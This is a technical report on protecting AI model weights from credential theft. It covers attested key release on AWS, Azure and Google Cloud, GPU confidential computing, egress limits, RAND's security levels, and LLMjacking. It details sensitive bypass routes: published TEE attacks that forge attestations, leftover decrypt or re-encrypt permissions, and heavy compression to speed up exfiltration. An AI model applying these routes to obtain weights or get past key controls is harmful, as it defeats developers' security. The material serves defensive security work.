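The third step depends on the developer. AWS lets the customer choose the public key. The matching private key stays inside the server only if the approved software creates it there and never sends it out. A badly written program could save it to a disk or a log.

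### The stolen credential against the new rule

AWS gives an example of a key policy for attested servers. Shortened, and with data-reader as the role, it amounts to this:

Role allowed: data-reader

Action allowed: decrypt with this key

Required measurement of the start-up code: 6b9b3d89…

Required measurement of the start-up command: 00000000…

The last line is there because someone could start the approved code with different instructions, which might change what it does.

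Suppose a thief has copied data-reader's credential, and the developer encrypted the weights before uploading them. S3 sends him the two-terabyte encrypted file and the encrypted data key. He then asks the key service to decrypt the data key. His signature is valid and the policy names his role, which was enough in every earlier version of this theft. But his request contains no attestation document, and AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* confirms that the key service refuses such a request, so he cannot decrypt the weights.

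He can't write the document himself. The key service relies on Amazon's signature, and callers cannot supply their own signing certificate, according to AWS's *How to make attested calls to Amazon KMS*. If he rents a server from Amazon, he can get a genuine document, but it will contain the measurements of his own software. A document copied from one of the developer's servers would have the right measurements, but the key service would encrypt the data key with that server's public key, and he doesn't have the matching private key.

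The rule also helps against a thief with administrator rights in the account that holds the data. With a restricted key, he could still read the weights by taking on the training job's role. Under this rule, he also needs a server running the approved image. He could start one, and the key service would release the data key to it. If the image allows no logins and has no function for exporting files, he could run the model but not copy it.

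Verification helps less against a thief who gets control of an approved server. The hashes stop him from adding programs that the image would have to load at start-up, but not from exploiting a flaw in the approved software while it runs. The server's start-up measurements stay the same after he takes over, so it still passes the key service's check.

Attestation can prove that a server is running a particular program, but someone still has to check whether the program is safe. If a developer installs an update from a hijacked library before building the image, the build measures the malicious code along with everything else, and the developer approves it. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* puts attacks on outside libraries beyond its scope and assumes that the data's owners have audited the software.

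### Why S3 cannot decrypt the weights

None of this works with S3's own encryption, as far as AWS's documentation shows. AWS's *GetObject* lists every field that a caller can include in a request to read a file. None is for an attestation document, and the request has no body that could hold one. If the file is encrypted under a key-service key, S3 rejects any read request that includes an encryption header.

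S3 also could not use the data key. The server-side encryption that AWS describes requires S3 to receive a readable data key, but an attested request never returns one. Even if S3 could pass on the model server's attestation document, the data key would come back encrypted so that only the model server could read it, and S3 could not decrypt the file.

AWS does not state this limit outright, but it follows from how the two services work. If a developer required attestation for a key that S3 uses, the developer's own downloads would fail along with the thief's.

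Attestation on AWS therefore requires client-side encryption, and the data must still be encrypted when it reaches the model server. The server then contacts the key service directly. S3's own layer of encryption has to use a different key, since S3 couldn't meet the attestation rule. Amazon's library automatically attaches the attestation document to each request made from an enclave, but on a whole server the developer's own code has to attach it.

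### Permissions that bypass the check

An attestation rule protects the weights only if no other rule allows decryption without attestation. If a developer keeps the default key policy's account-wide statement, verified servers can decrypt the weights, but so can any role in the account with ordinary permission to decrypt. AWS suggests changing that statement to cover everything except decryption.

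Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for unsafe settings, rates this mistake as high severity. It flags any key meant for enclaves if a rule allows decryption without attestation, because an intruder on the server that hosts the enclave could then use the key.

The key service can also re-encrypt a data key, moving it from one master key to another. AWS does not list re-encryption among the operations that can carry an attestation condition, and Prowler does not check for it. Someone with permission to re-encrypt could move the data key to a master key that has no such condition. A developer should therefore deny re-encryption for the weights' key except during planned changes.

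Key administrators can remove the condition from the policy, just as they can add a user to it. The case for two-person approval is stronger here because the policy will change more often. Each new version of the image has a new measurement, and a developer may release several versions a week.

To avoid constant changes, an AWS policy can require software signed with a certain certificate instead of one exact image, so an update passes if the developer has signed it. Anyone who can sign images can then get the data key, which makes the signing system as valuable to a thief as the credential used to be. Old images also still pass, including ones with known flaws, until the developer replaces the certificate.

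The log becomes more useful. When an enclave makes an attested request, the log records the enclave's identifier and measurements, according to AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS*. AWS logs measurements for whole servers too. The team that manages the keys could search for successful decryptions that lack these details. Finding one would mean that some rule still lets requests bypass the check.

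### Azure's secure key release

Microsoft's version, secure key release, works with several kinds of environment, including virtual machines on AMD processors that encrypt the machine's memory. The virtual machine gets a hardware report and sends it to Microsoft's attestation service. If the report is genuine, the service returns a signed token describing the machine. The machine sends this token to Azure's key service, along with an ordinary identity token that identifies the requester.

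In Microsoft's example, the attestation token is valid for eight hours. A thief who copied both tokens in that time could request the key, but Azure encrypts it with a public key, and the virtual machine protects the matching private key. As on AWS, the thief couldn't decrypt what he received.

AWS keeps the master key in its own hardware and returns only a data key. Azure releases the protected key itself, which the customer must mark as exportable when creating it. If that key is the master key for many files, a machine that receives it can decrypt all of them without further requests, so the log will not show each file being decrypted. The key team also cannot take the key back by changing a policy. A separate key for each model would limit the damage.

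How much the check proves depends on the release policy. The basic example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires a genuine AMD processor with memory protection and a virtual machine that meets Azure's standard for confidential machines. It does not require any particular software. Other Azure customers can rent such a machine, so a thief with a copied identity token could apparently run his own software on one and pass the check.

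Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes stricter policies. One names a single virtual machine, and another requires a specific hash of the configuration for the machine's containers, which are packaged programs. The second kind is much better for model weights because it ties the key to approved software and still lets the developer start new machines.

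Azure lets a customer make a key's release policy permanent, so that nobody, including key administrators, can weaken it later, though Microsoft's example leaves this setting off. A permanent policy would be awkward for a developer that updates its software often, because each new version might need a new key.

Azure's storage service doesn't verify the machine either. Microsoft's *Secrets and Key Management* describes reading encrypted data from storage into a trusted execution environment and decrypting it there, which again requires encrypting the weights before upload.

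### Google's Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space uses attestation at an earlier point. A virtual machine starts from a minimal Google operating system that loads one container and allows no remote login. A virtual security chip signs measurements of the start-up code, the operating system and the container. Google's attestation service checks these measurements and issues an identity token. If the facts in the token meet the data owner's conditions, the machine can exchange the token for a short-lived access token.

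One such condition, from Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, requires the container's hash to match a specified value. The owner should also exclude Google's debug image, which is for testing.

Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* applies this to a model. A fictional company called Primus owns the model, and another, Secundus, runs it without being able to copy it. Even if Secundus has full administrator rights over the cloud project where the model runs, it can't get the access token, because Primus's conditions apply to the software, not to the people who started it.

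The access token can authorize the use of a key or a storage bucket, so a developer on Google Cloud could require attestation for ordinary downloads without encrypting the weights first. The storage service would decrypt the files for a verified machine in the usual way.

But the access token is itself a credential. Google's design keeps it on the verified machine by encrypting network connections, shutting out remote logins and keeping tokens out of the machine's logs. AWS and Azure encrypt their reply so that it is useless on any other machine, but Google's documented steps include nothing similar. If a flaw in the developer's program exposed the access token, a thief could probably use it elsewhere until it expired.

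The same is true if a developer uses Confidential Space with S3. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*, machines running it have been able to integrate with AWS since March 2025. Google Cloud explains that such a machine can present its attestation to AWS's permission system. The developer could then restrict a role to verified machines, and S3 could decrypt files for that role as usual. This makes the credential harder to obtain, but S3 could not tell the machine from a thief with a copy of the credential.

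| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a verified machine receives | A data key | The protected key itself | A short-lived access token |
| What stops a thief from using a copied reply | Only the server's private key can open it | Only the virtual machine's private key can open it | Nothing in the token itself, but it soon expires |
| Who checks the attestation | Amazon | Microsoft | Google or, since May 2026, Intel |
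| Must the developer encrypt before upload? | Yes | Yes | Not if the token opens the bucket |

Intel's role on Google Cloud gives a customer a second check on the machine from outside the cloud provider. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Azure allows this. According to its introduction to secure key release, Azure accepts only Microsoft's attestation service, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says other services may work if their tokens have the right form.

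On AWS, the developer also has to choose between an enclave and a whole server. An enclave is isolated from the rest of its server, so an intruder elsewhere on the server can't simply read its memory. With a whole server, AWS leaves it to the developer to remove logins and other ways in. But enclaves can't use graphics chips, so a large model needs a whole server.

### From the processor to the graphics chip

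Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory. A shielded virtual machine protects the weights only until it sends them to that memory, so the GPU needs protection too.

On NVIDIA's recent chips, the weights pass through these stages:

1. They arrive at the virtual machine as ciphertext. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the host computer's operators can't read it.
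2. The virtual machine gathers attestations from the processor and the GPU and sends both to a key broker, a service that decides whether to release the key.
3. The broker has the evidence checked against approved values, and NVIDIA's own service can check the part about the GPU. If both pass, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
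5. It encrypts them again to send them across the connection to the GPU.
6. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory and starts work.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the key-release steps, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) covers the transfer to the GPU. The connection between the CPU and GPU is also protected against tampering, according to Ubuntu, whose operating system runs on such machines at Google Cloud.

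The weights are therefore readable in two places, the virtual machine's memory and the GPU's protected region. Red Hat describes hardware firewalls around the GPU's region that block the host's software and administrators.

A key policy has to cover both the processor and the GPU. If it checks only the processor, the key service could release the key to a genuine confidential virtual machine connected to an unprotected GPU. The measurements that AWS recommends for its key policies describe how the server started, not whether a GPU has its protection turned on. To check that, a developer needs a broker that examines the GPU's evidence, as in NVIDIA's design.

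Google made Confidential Space generally available with NVIDIA's H100 on April 29, 2026. Five days later it listed a fault that could keep a program from starting when an H100 was attached, and gave a restart as the workaround.

### What each party can see

NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for a model owner that wants to run its model on computers operated by a company it doesn't trust. The customer wants to keep its data hidden from the owner. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control as follows.

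| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the approved software image and the rules for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and operating logs |
| Platform operator | The physical servers, network, storage and start-up of virtual machines | Readable weights, their keys and the memory of running machines |
| Provider of the confidential computing software | The tools that start the machine, collect attestations and turn on GPU protection | The keys in use, unless it also runs the key-release service |
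| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the key service's settings | Administration of the servers and virtual machines |
| Customer | The data that goes in, and what happens to the answers and logs | Readable weights, their keys and the inner workings of the model |

The platform operator's row stands out most because the operator can switch off the servers or refuse to start them, but can't read the weights with its normal tools. In an ordinary data center, an administrator with full control of a machine can read whatever is in its memory, and so can a thief who steals that administrator's credential.

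The parties can agree on signed software and its measurements without showing each other all their source code. NVIDIA says that sensitive uses may still need an outside audit, or builds that others can reproduce to check that the software matches its source.

NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model owner, a flaw in the software that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. It also does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing.

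The administrator who controls the approved measurements matters most for credential theft, because they can approve a program that copies the weights out, and the hardware will correctly attest that this program is running. A thief would need that administrator's credential, or one for the system that builds the software, instead of one from a model server. Far fewer people and machines should have such credentials, and none of the credentials has to be on a server that answers public requests.

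An AI developer that runs its own model in a rented data center would be the model owner, the customer and usually the key-release authority. NVIDIA's division of roles would protect it from the cloud's staff but not from mistakes by its own staff. To protect itself if its own credentials are stolen, the developer has to divide the work internally, so that the people who run the servers can't approve new software or change the release rules.

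### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers also send weights to customers who want to run a model on their own infrastructure, for instance to keep their data in their own country. A contract may forbid copying, but the developer can't enforce it once the customer has readable weights. In September 2026, a confidential computing company called OPAQUE released an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what the standard contains and how its demonstration works.

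The standard lets a developer set the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. Before loading the weights, the machine requests a challenge from a key broker, a value that the broker will accept only once. The machine's attestation then links the challenge to a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the reply. The developer can also require an attestation from the GPU.

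The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates behind them have not been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. The challenge keeps anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can use it. The developer can withdraw access later, which would stop a machine from getting the key again but would not by itself remove weights it had already decrypted.

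OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that existing products protect the customer from the model, while this one "protects the model from the customer". It would also protect against someone who steals the customer's credential and copies the encrypted files to his own computer, because he couldn't supply the attestation either.

The evidence that it works on real chips comes from OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The company also says two independent builds of its software tools produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is reassuring about the software but doesn't test the hardware.

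The public demonstration doesn't use protected hardware. The broker and the machine requesting the key are parts of one ordinary Python program, the attestation is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder. The standard comes with 91 tests, which also use synthetic certificates and skip the check of the GPU's signature. A developer whose code passes all 91 tests knows that the code follows the rules as written, but still has to test the machines it plans to use.

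OPAQUE has released the standard as a developer preview. It acknowledges that if an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot tell the attacker's signature from the chip's.

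## The view that weights will be decrypted somewhere, so copying must be limited

Even a machine that passes every check before it receives the key must decrypt the weights to train the model, test it or answer users. Some security engineers conclude that a thief will sooner or later take over an identity that is allowed to read the weights. They want developers to make copying large amounts of data slow, easy to notice and impossible without a second person's approval.

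People who hold this view rely mainly on an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. It works because model weights can take up terabytes, which take a while to send even over a fast connection, while a stolen password can be sent in an instant.

### How long it takes to copy a model

At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

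time in seconds = 16 trillion bits ÷ bits per second

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy this model in about 27 minutes. A limit of 100 megabits per second raises this to 44 hours, and a limit of 10 megabits per second raises it to 18.5 days. The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. Capital One took four months to notice its breach, and in that time a thief could have copied this model six times even at 10 megabits per second.

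A thief may not need all 2 terabytes, as the research organization RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

| Egress limit | All weights, 16 bits each (2 TB) | All weights, 4 bits each (500 GB) | A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each (125 GB) |
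|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |

RAND therefore advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

Even that may be too optimistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress a model far more than a company that has to serve users quickly can, because he can repair the damage later with further training. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. At 0.58 bits per weight it scored 48.4 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected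 from guessing.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test how well the compressed model worked.

A thief can also take the weights in pieces, a little each day or from several servers at once. A limit on each connection won't stop this, so the developer has to add up everything that leaves and keep the count for months. Brown and colleagues also tried having the server transform its weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief could undo most of this with little effort for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was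 much harder. Brown and colleagues had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and it helps only after a theft.

### The traffic a text service needs

The lowest limit a developer can set depends on how much data its servers have to send. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A service with 100 million daily users would then send 24 trillion bits a day, an average of 278 megabits per second.

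That is more than the whole model every day. If the developer set one limit for the entire service, a thief who took over all its capacity could copy the weights in 16 hours. Separate limits on small groups of servers work much better. A group that serves 100,000 users needs only 278 kilobits per second on average, and copying the model at that speed would take almost two years. The limit would have to be somewhat higher to allow for busy hours, and a thief who controlled ten groups could copy a different tenth of the model from each.

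The developer can also inspect outgoing traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer to a user. A thief on the server would then have to hide the weights inside answers to accounts he controls. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

days = model size ÷ (bits per user per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

They assume at most 200,000 accounts, with hidden data making up at most a tenth of each answer. The table applies these limits to the 2-terabyte model, first uncompressed and then compressed by a factor of 32, the ratio they use.

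| What each user receives in a day | Bits per user | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 3,333 days | 104 days |
| Text and one image | 12 million | 65 days | 2 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 3.3 days | 2.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 2.1 hours | 4 minutes |

The limit therefore protects a text service much better than one that sends video. A developer can keep most of that protection by putting the language model on separate servers that send only text to the machines that produce speech and pictures.

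Compression also makes a slow theft more likely to succeed. If we assume the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the thief each day, the thief has about a 4 percent chance of finishing the text-only theft without compression and a 90 percent chance with it. This calculation ignores the possibility that a busier thief is easier to notice.

### Storage outside the limit

Limiting traffic out of the developer's network does not help if the weights are also in an ordinary S3 bucket. S3 sends files over Amazon's connections, so a thief can download them to his own computer without going through the limited network. The developer has to either configure the bucket to reject requests from outside that network, or encrypt the weights before upload and release the key only to machines inside the network.

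Each additional copy of the weights needs the same protection. RAND wanted developers to keep weights on a few centrally managed systems, where employees couldn't freely make another copy for an experiment. It doubted that standard cloud services could isolate the weights well enough to protect them from capable states, but thought a more specialized service might.

### RAND's five security levels

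RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good ordinary practice. SL3 should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees, SL4 most routine operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time.

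Strict limits on copying begin at SL3. RAND recommended that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. A thief with one employee's credential could then request a copy but would need other people to approve it.

This protection fails if the software lets someone bypass the approval, such as with a button for urgent changes, or if the thief steals two people's credentials. For SL4, RAND added a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that others have time to object. This would prevent a thief using several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

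People can't approve every use of a key or every automatic restart of a model server. Servers and most staff therefore need narrow interfaces that let them use a model without being able to read its files. The simplest interface accepts text and returns text. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggested two functions that exchange only the model's inputs and outputs and the corrections calculated from them. Such functions need careful design, because even one that returns a single weight per call could let a program copy the model by calling it a trillion times.

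Some research needs freer access. RAND proposed letting researchers run any code they like on a machine with a very low output limit, for example one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a thief with one researcher's account would need almost 42 years to take the 500-gigabyte version of the model. But RAND's example allows 50 accounts, which together could take it in ten months, so the developer also has to monitor the total output. RAND's other option was a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out.

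Narrow interfaces would disrupt existing work. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users full access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The experts disagreed even more about egress limits. For SL4, RAND suggested using hardware, such as deliberately slow cables, to keep each protected site's total yearly output below about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, enough to send text to roughly 9,000 users. If the developer also calculates the limit as if the model were ten times smaller, it is enough for only about 900 users. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and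 easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. The second group seems right that a 5 percent limit would harm a large public service, which would need thousands of separate sites. A looser limit could still make a theft take days instead of minutes.

### What has changed since 2024

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a more detailed plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a nonprofit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft, from March 2026, puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only signed and tested code can run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively.

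Hardware limits the outgoing traffic so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The draft sets no percentage and leaves each developer to calculate a limit from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It states that the method assumes the model is much larger than the output people need from it. If that stops being true, the developer needs other protection. The draft suggests reducing the output by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's much longer written reasoning inside.

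Two people must authorize operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft recommends enforcing this technically, for instance by splitting a secret between them so that neither can act alone.

The largest change from RAND's study is who uses the model. RAND wanted new hardware that could serve the public without releasing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for a company that uses its best models internally, to do AI research, with no connection to outside networks. This removes most of the traffic that makes a low limit impractical, but it doesn't help a developer protect a model it sells to millions of people.

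Low limits also make it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. The draft lists as an open question whether this would rule out such training.

RAND has since extended its five levels to the research insights behind models. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and because an egress limit does little to protect an idea that fits on one page.

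### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its controls most directly. Its *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, states that the company requires two people to authorize access to model weights and had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place. Anthropic said it expected to reach stronger limits later. It gave no speeds, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take. In a fuller report on the same safeguards, Anthropic wrote that its first version "will almost certainly not be perfect".

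Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy as excluding "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". This exclusion matters for two-person approval because one of the two people could be such an insider.

Anthropic's current practice may be stricter, since its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details of its protections to avoid helping attackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of the company's safety policy, in force since February 2026, recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, including protection against insiders up to the chief executive. The recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4.

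OpenAI's statements are more general. Pakistan Today's *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose high cybersecurity risk* (2025) reports that the company said in December 2025 that it relied on access controls, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and restricted egress for the environments where models run. Blockport presents these as advice, while OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as an explanation of its own practices. Neither description gives a limit on transfer speed or lists copying weights among the actions that need approval from more than one person.

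None of these documents describes Google DeepMind's controls. A former security chief of the company contributed to the SL5 draft, as did senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their participation is not evidence that any of the three companies follows the draft.

### Thieves who use the model where it is

A thief may only want to use a model, which he can do without copying its weights. If he steals a credential that allows him to send requests to the model, he can have the developer's or cloud provider's servers run it for him. The servers decrypt the weights as usual, and only answers leave the network. Encryption before upload, verified machines and egress limits don't prevent this, even when they work as intended.

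Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a growing trade in such access. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated cases in finance, retail, technology and transportation that year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the thieves' usage cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some companies reached $1 million before they cut off access.

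*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives more detail from the same report. One thief sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In another case, a criminal service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to one victim. Several victims had never turned on the AI services in their cloud accounts, so the thieves turned them on.

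This traffic would fit easily within an egress limit. If each of the 500,000 answers was a page long, together they came to about 1.5 gigabytes, or just over 400 kilobits per second for eight hours. That is about 4 percent of a 10-megabit-per-second limit.

Using a model through a stolen credential does less lasting damage than stealing its weights, because the victim can end the thief's access by revoking the credential but cannot take back a copied file. The thief also remains subject to whatever monitoring and refusals the service applies to its users. A credential for an internal version without those safeguards would be more dangerous, which is why RAND wanted no route to a capable model to bypass them. A thief could also train an imitation on the model's answers, but Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform significantly worse than the original.

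Google recommends limiting use through spending caps, quotas for each model, and keys that work only for certain models. It also advises companies to treat any unexpected activation of an AI service as a critical incident. The caps have to take effect automatically, because a person may react too late. Shivam (2026) describes a case, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

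## Whether key release to verified machines withstands attack and works at frontier scale

Engineers who want to limit copying expect a thief to get past every other check sooner or later. Engineers who favor verified machines answer that a stolen credential is of little use without the right attestation. That protection depends on the hardware that produces the attestation and the people who decide which software to approve. It also helps an AI developer only if the largest models can run on such hardware at a reasonable speed.

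### Attacks on the processors

Since September 2025, academic researchers have published several attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors from Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP). In most of them, the attacker controls the host, meaning the physical server and the software that runs customers' virtual machines on it.

| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
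|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older memory | Physical access | $50 | Protected data on Intel, and a way to plant backdoors on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with older memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 | A key for forging attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Keys for forging Intel attestations, and a program's secret keys on AMD |
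| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Protected memory and forged attestations |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the host | $159 | Protected memory and forged attestations on Intel TDX |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Protected memory and forged attestations |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Data from protected virtual machines |

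The physical attacks use a small device that someone attaches to the server's memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from secondhand parts for under $1,000. The WireTap team needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed only one short visit to the machine and did the rest in software.

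The forged attestations matter most for model weights. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted, up-to-date status. With it, they could sign a report describing any software they liked, on any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected GPU jobs, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. A key broker that accepted those reports would have sent the key for a model's weights to a machine whose owner could read everything in its memory.

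Three of the 2026 attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious host software can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory on AMD processors, or forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* covers Fabricked, an earlier attack with much the same results. *SKYFALL* describes how data can leak from protected machines through the processor's internal memory.

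NVIDIA's GPUs keep the weights unencrypted in their protected memory because decrypting them at every use would be too slow, according to *CloakLM* (2026). This memory is in the same package as the chip, so attaching a device to it should be much harder than attaching one to a server's ordinary memory. None of the attacks in the table read weights from a GPU this way.

### What the chipmakers say

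Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change this position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD said it planned no fix for a physical attack that De Meulemeester and others had reported, for the same reason. Arm, whose processor designs many companies use, took the same view of the Battering RAM attack, according to The Hacker News (2025).

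AMD fixes the attacks that need only software. The Hacker News reported that AMD had released low-level updates for Mior and Skyfall dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the full firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. So some servers are probably still exposed. SecurityWeek reported that AMD had rated another attack, StackWarp, as low severity and had offered patches for its server chips since July 2025.

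Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted the physical attacks but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler form of memory encryption that gives up some guarantees. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption in current processors, so they expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

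The makers' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that machines in large cloud data centers resist such attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that customers buy confidential computing to protect their data even from the cloud provider. They list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways an attacker could reach the hardware.

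A developer that worries mainly about stolen credentials can accept the chipmakers' position if it trusts the data center's guards and staff. But RAND's two highest security levels require trusted execution environments that resist physical attack, and current Intel and AMD processors don't meet that requirement on their own. New processors would meet it if they could detect altered or outdated memory at terabyte scale and withstood attacks by independent researchers with physical access.

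### What a credential thief gains

Suppose a thief in another country has copied the credential of data-reader, the role that loads the weights. He can't use any of these attacks on the developer's server, because he can't attach a device to it and the role gives him no control over the host. The attacks help a dishonest technician or the company that operates the machine.

A thief can still carry out the software attacks with just a stolen credential if it belongs to someone who administers the hosts. In a rented data center, the cloud provider's staff administer them. If the developer owns the data center, its infrastructure team does, and one stolen login from that team could let a thief use an attack like Mior on every unpatched server.

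The thief could also buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key at home and forge a report that contains the approved measurements. If he sent this report with data-reader's credential, a key broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor might release the decryption key for the weights to him. He would not need physical access to the developer's servers. This attack is an inference from what Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, and they did not try it on a developer's weights.

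A developer that knows its own machines has a simple defense. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, or accepting only listed processors in known locations. A forged report from the thief's server would then fail because the server's processor is not on the list. AWS's own attestation avoids this problem because Amazon's hypervisor signs the report, so a thief can't forge it with an Intel key from elsewhere.

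A list of approved machines does not help a developer that sends weights to a customer's own data center, because the customer has physical access to those machines. The Weight Custody Manifest and NVIDIA's design for running private models on a customer's computers are both meant for this situation. A customer willing to break its contract could build one of these devices for less than the price of a laptop. The developer would then be relying on the contract, as it did before it adopted confidential computing.

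A related flaw affects network connections to verified machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the client had checked a genuine one. The protocol checks the machine's software but not its location, which is another reason to list permitted machines.

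### The signatures on an attestation

An attestation can be trusted only if nobody but the hardware's maker or the cloud provider can produce its digital signature. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists broken signatures among the risks. A thief who could forge signatures by breaking the cryptography mathematically would need neither a device nor a server, and could send a forged report with a stolen credential from anywhere.

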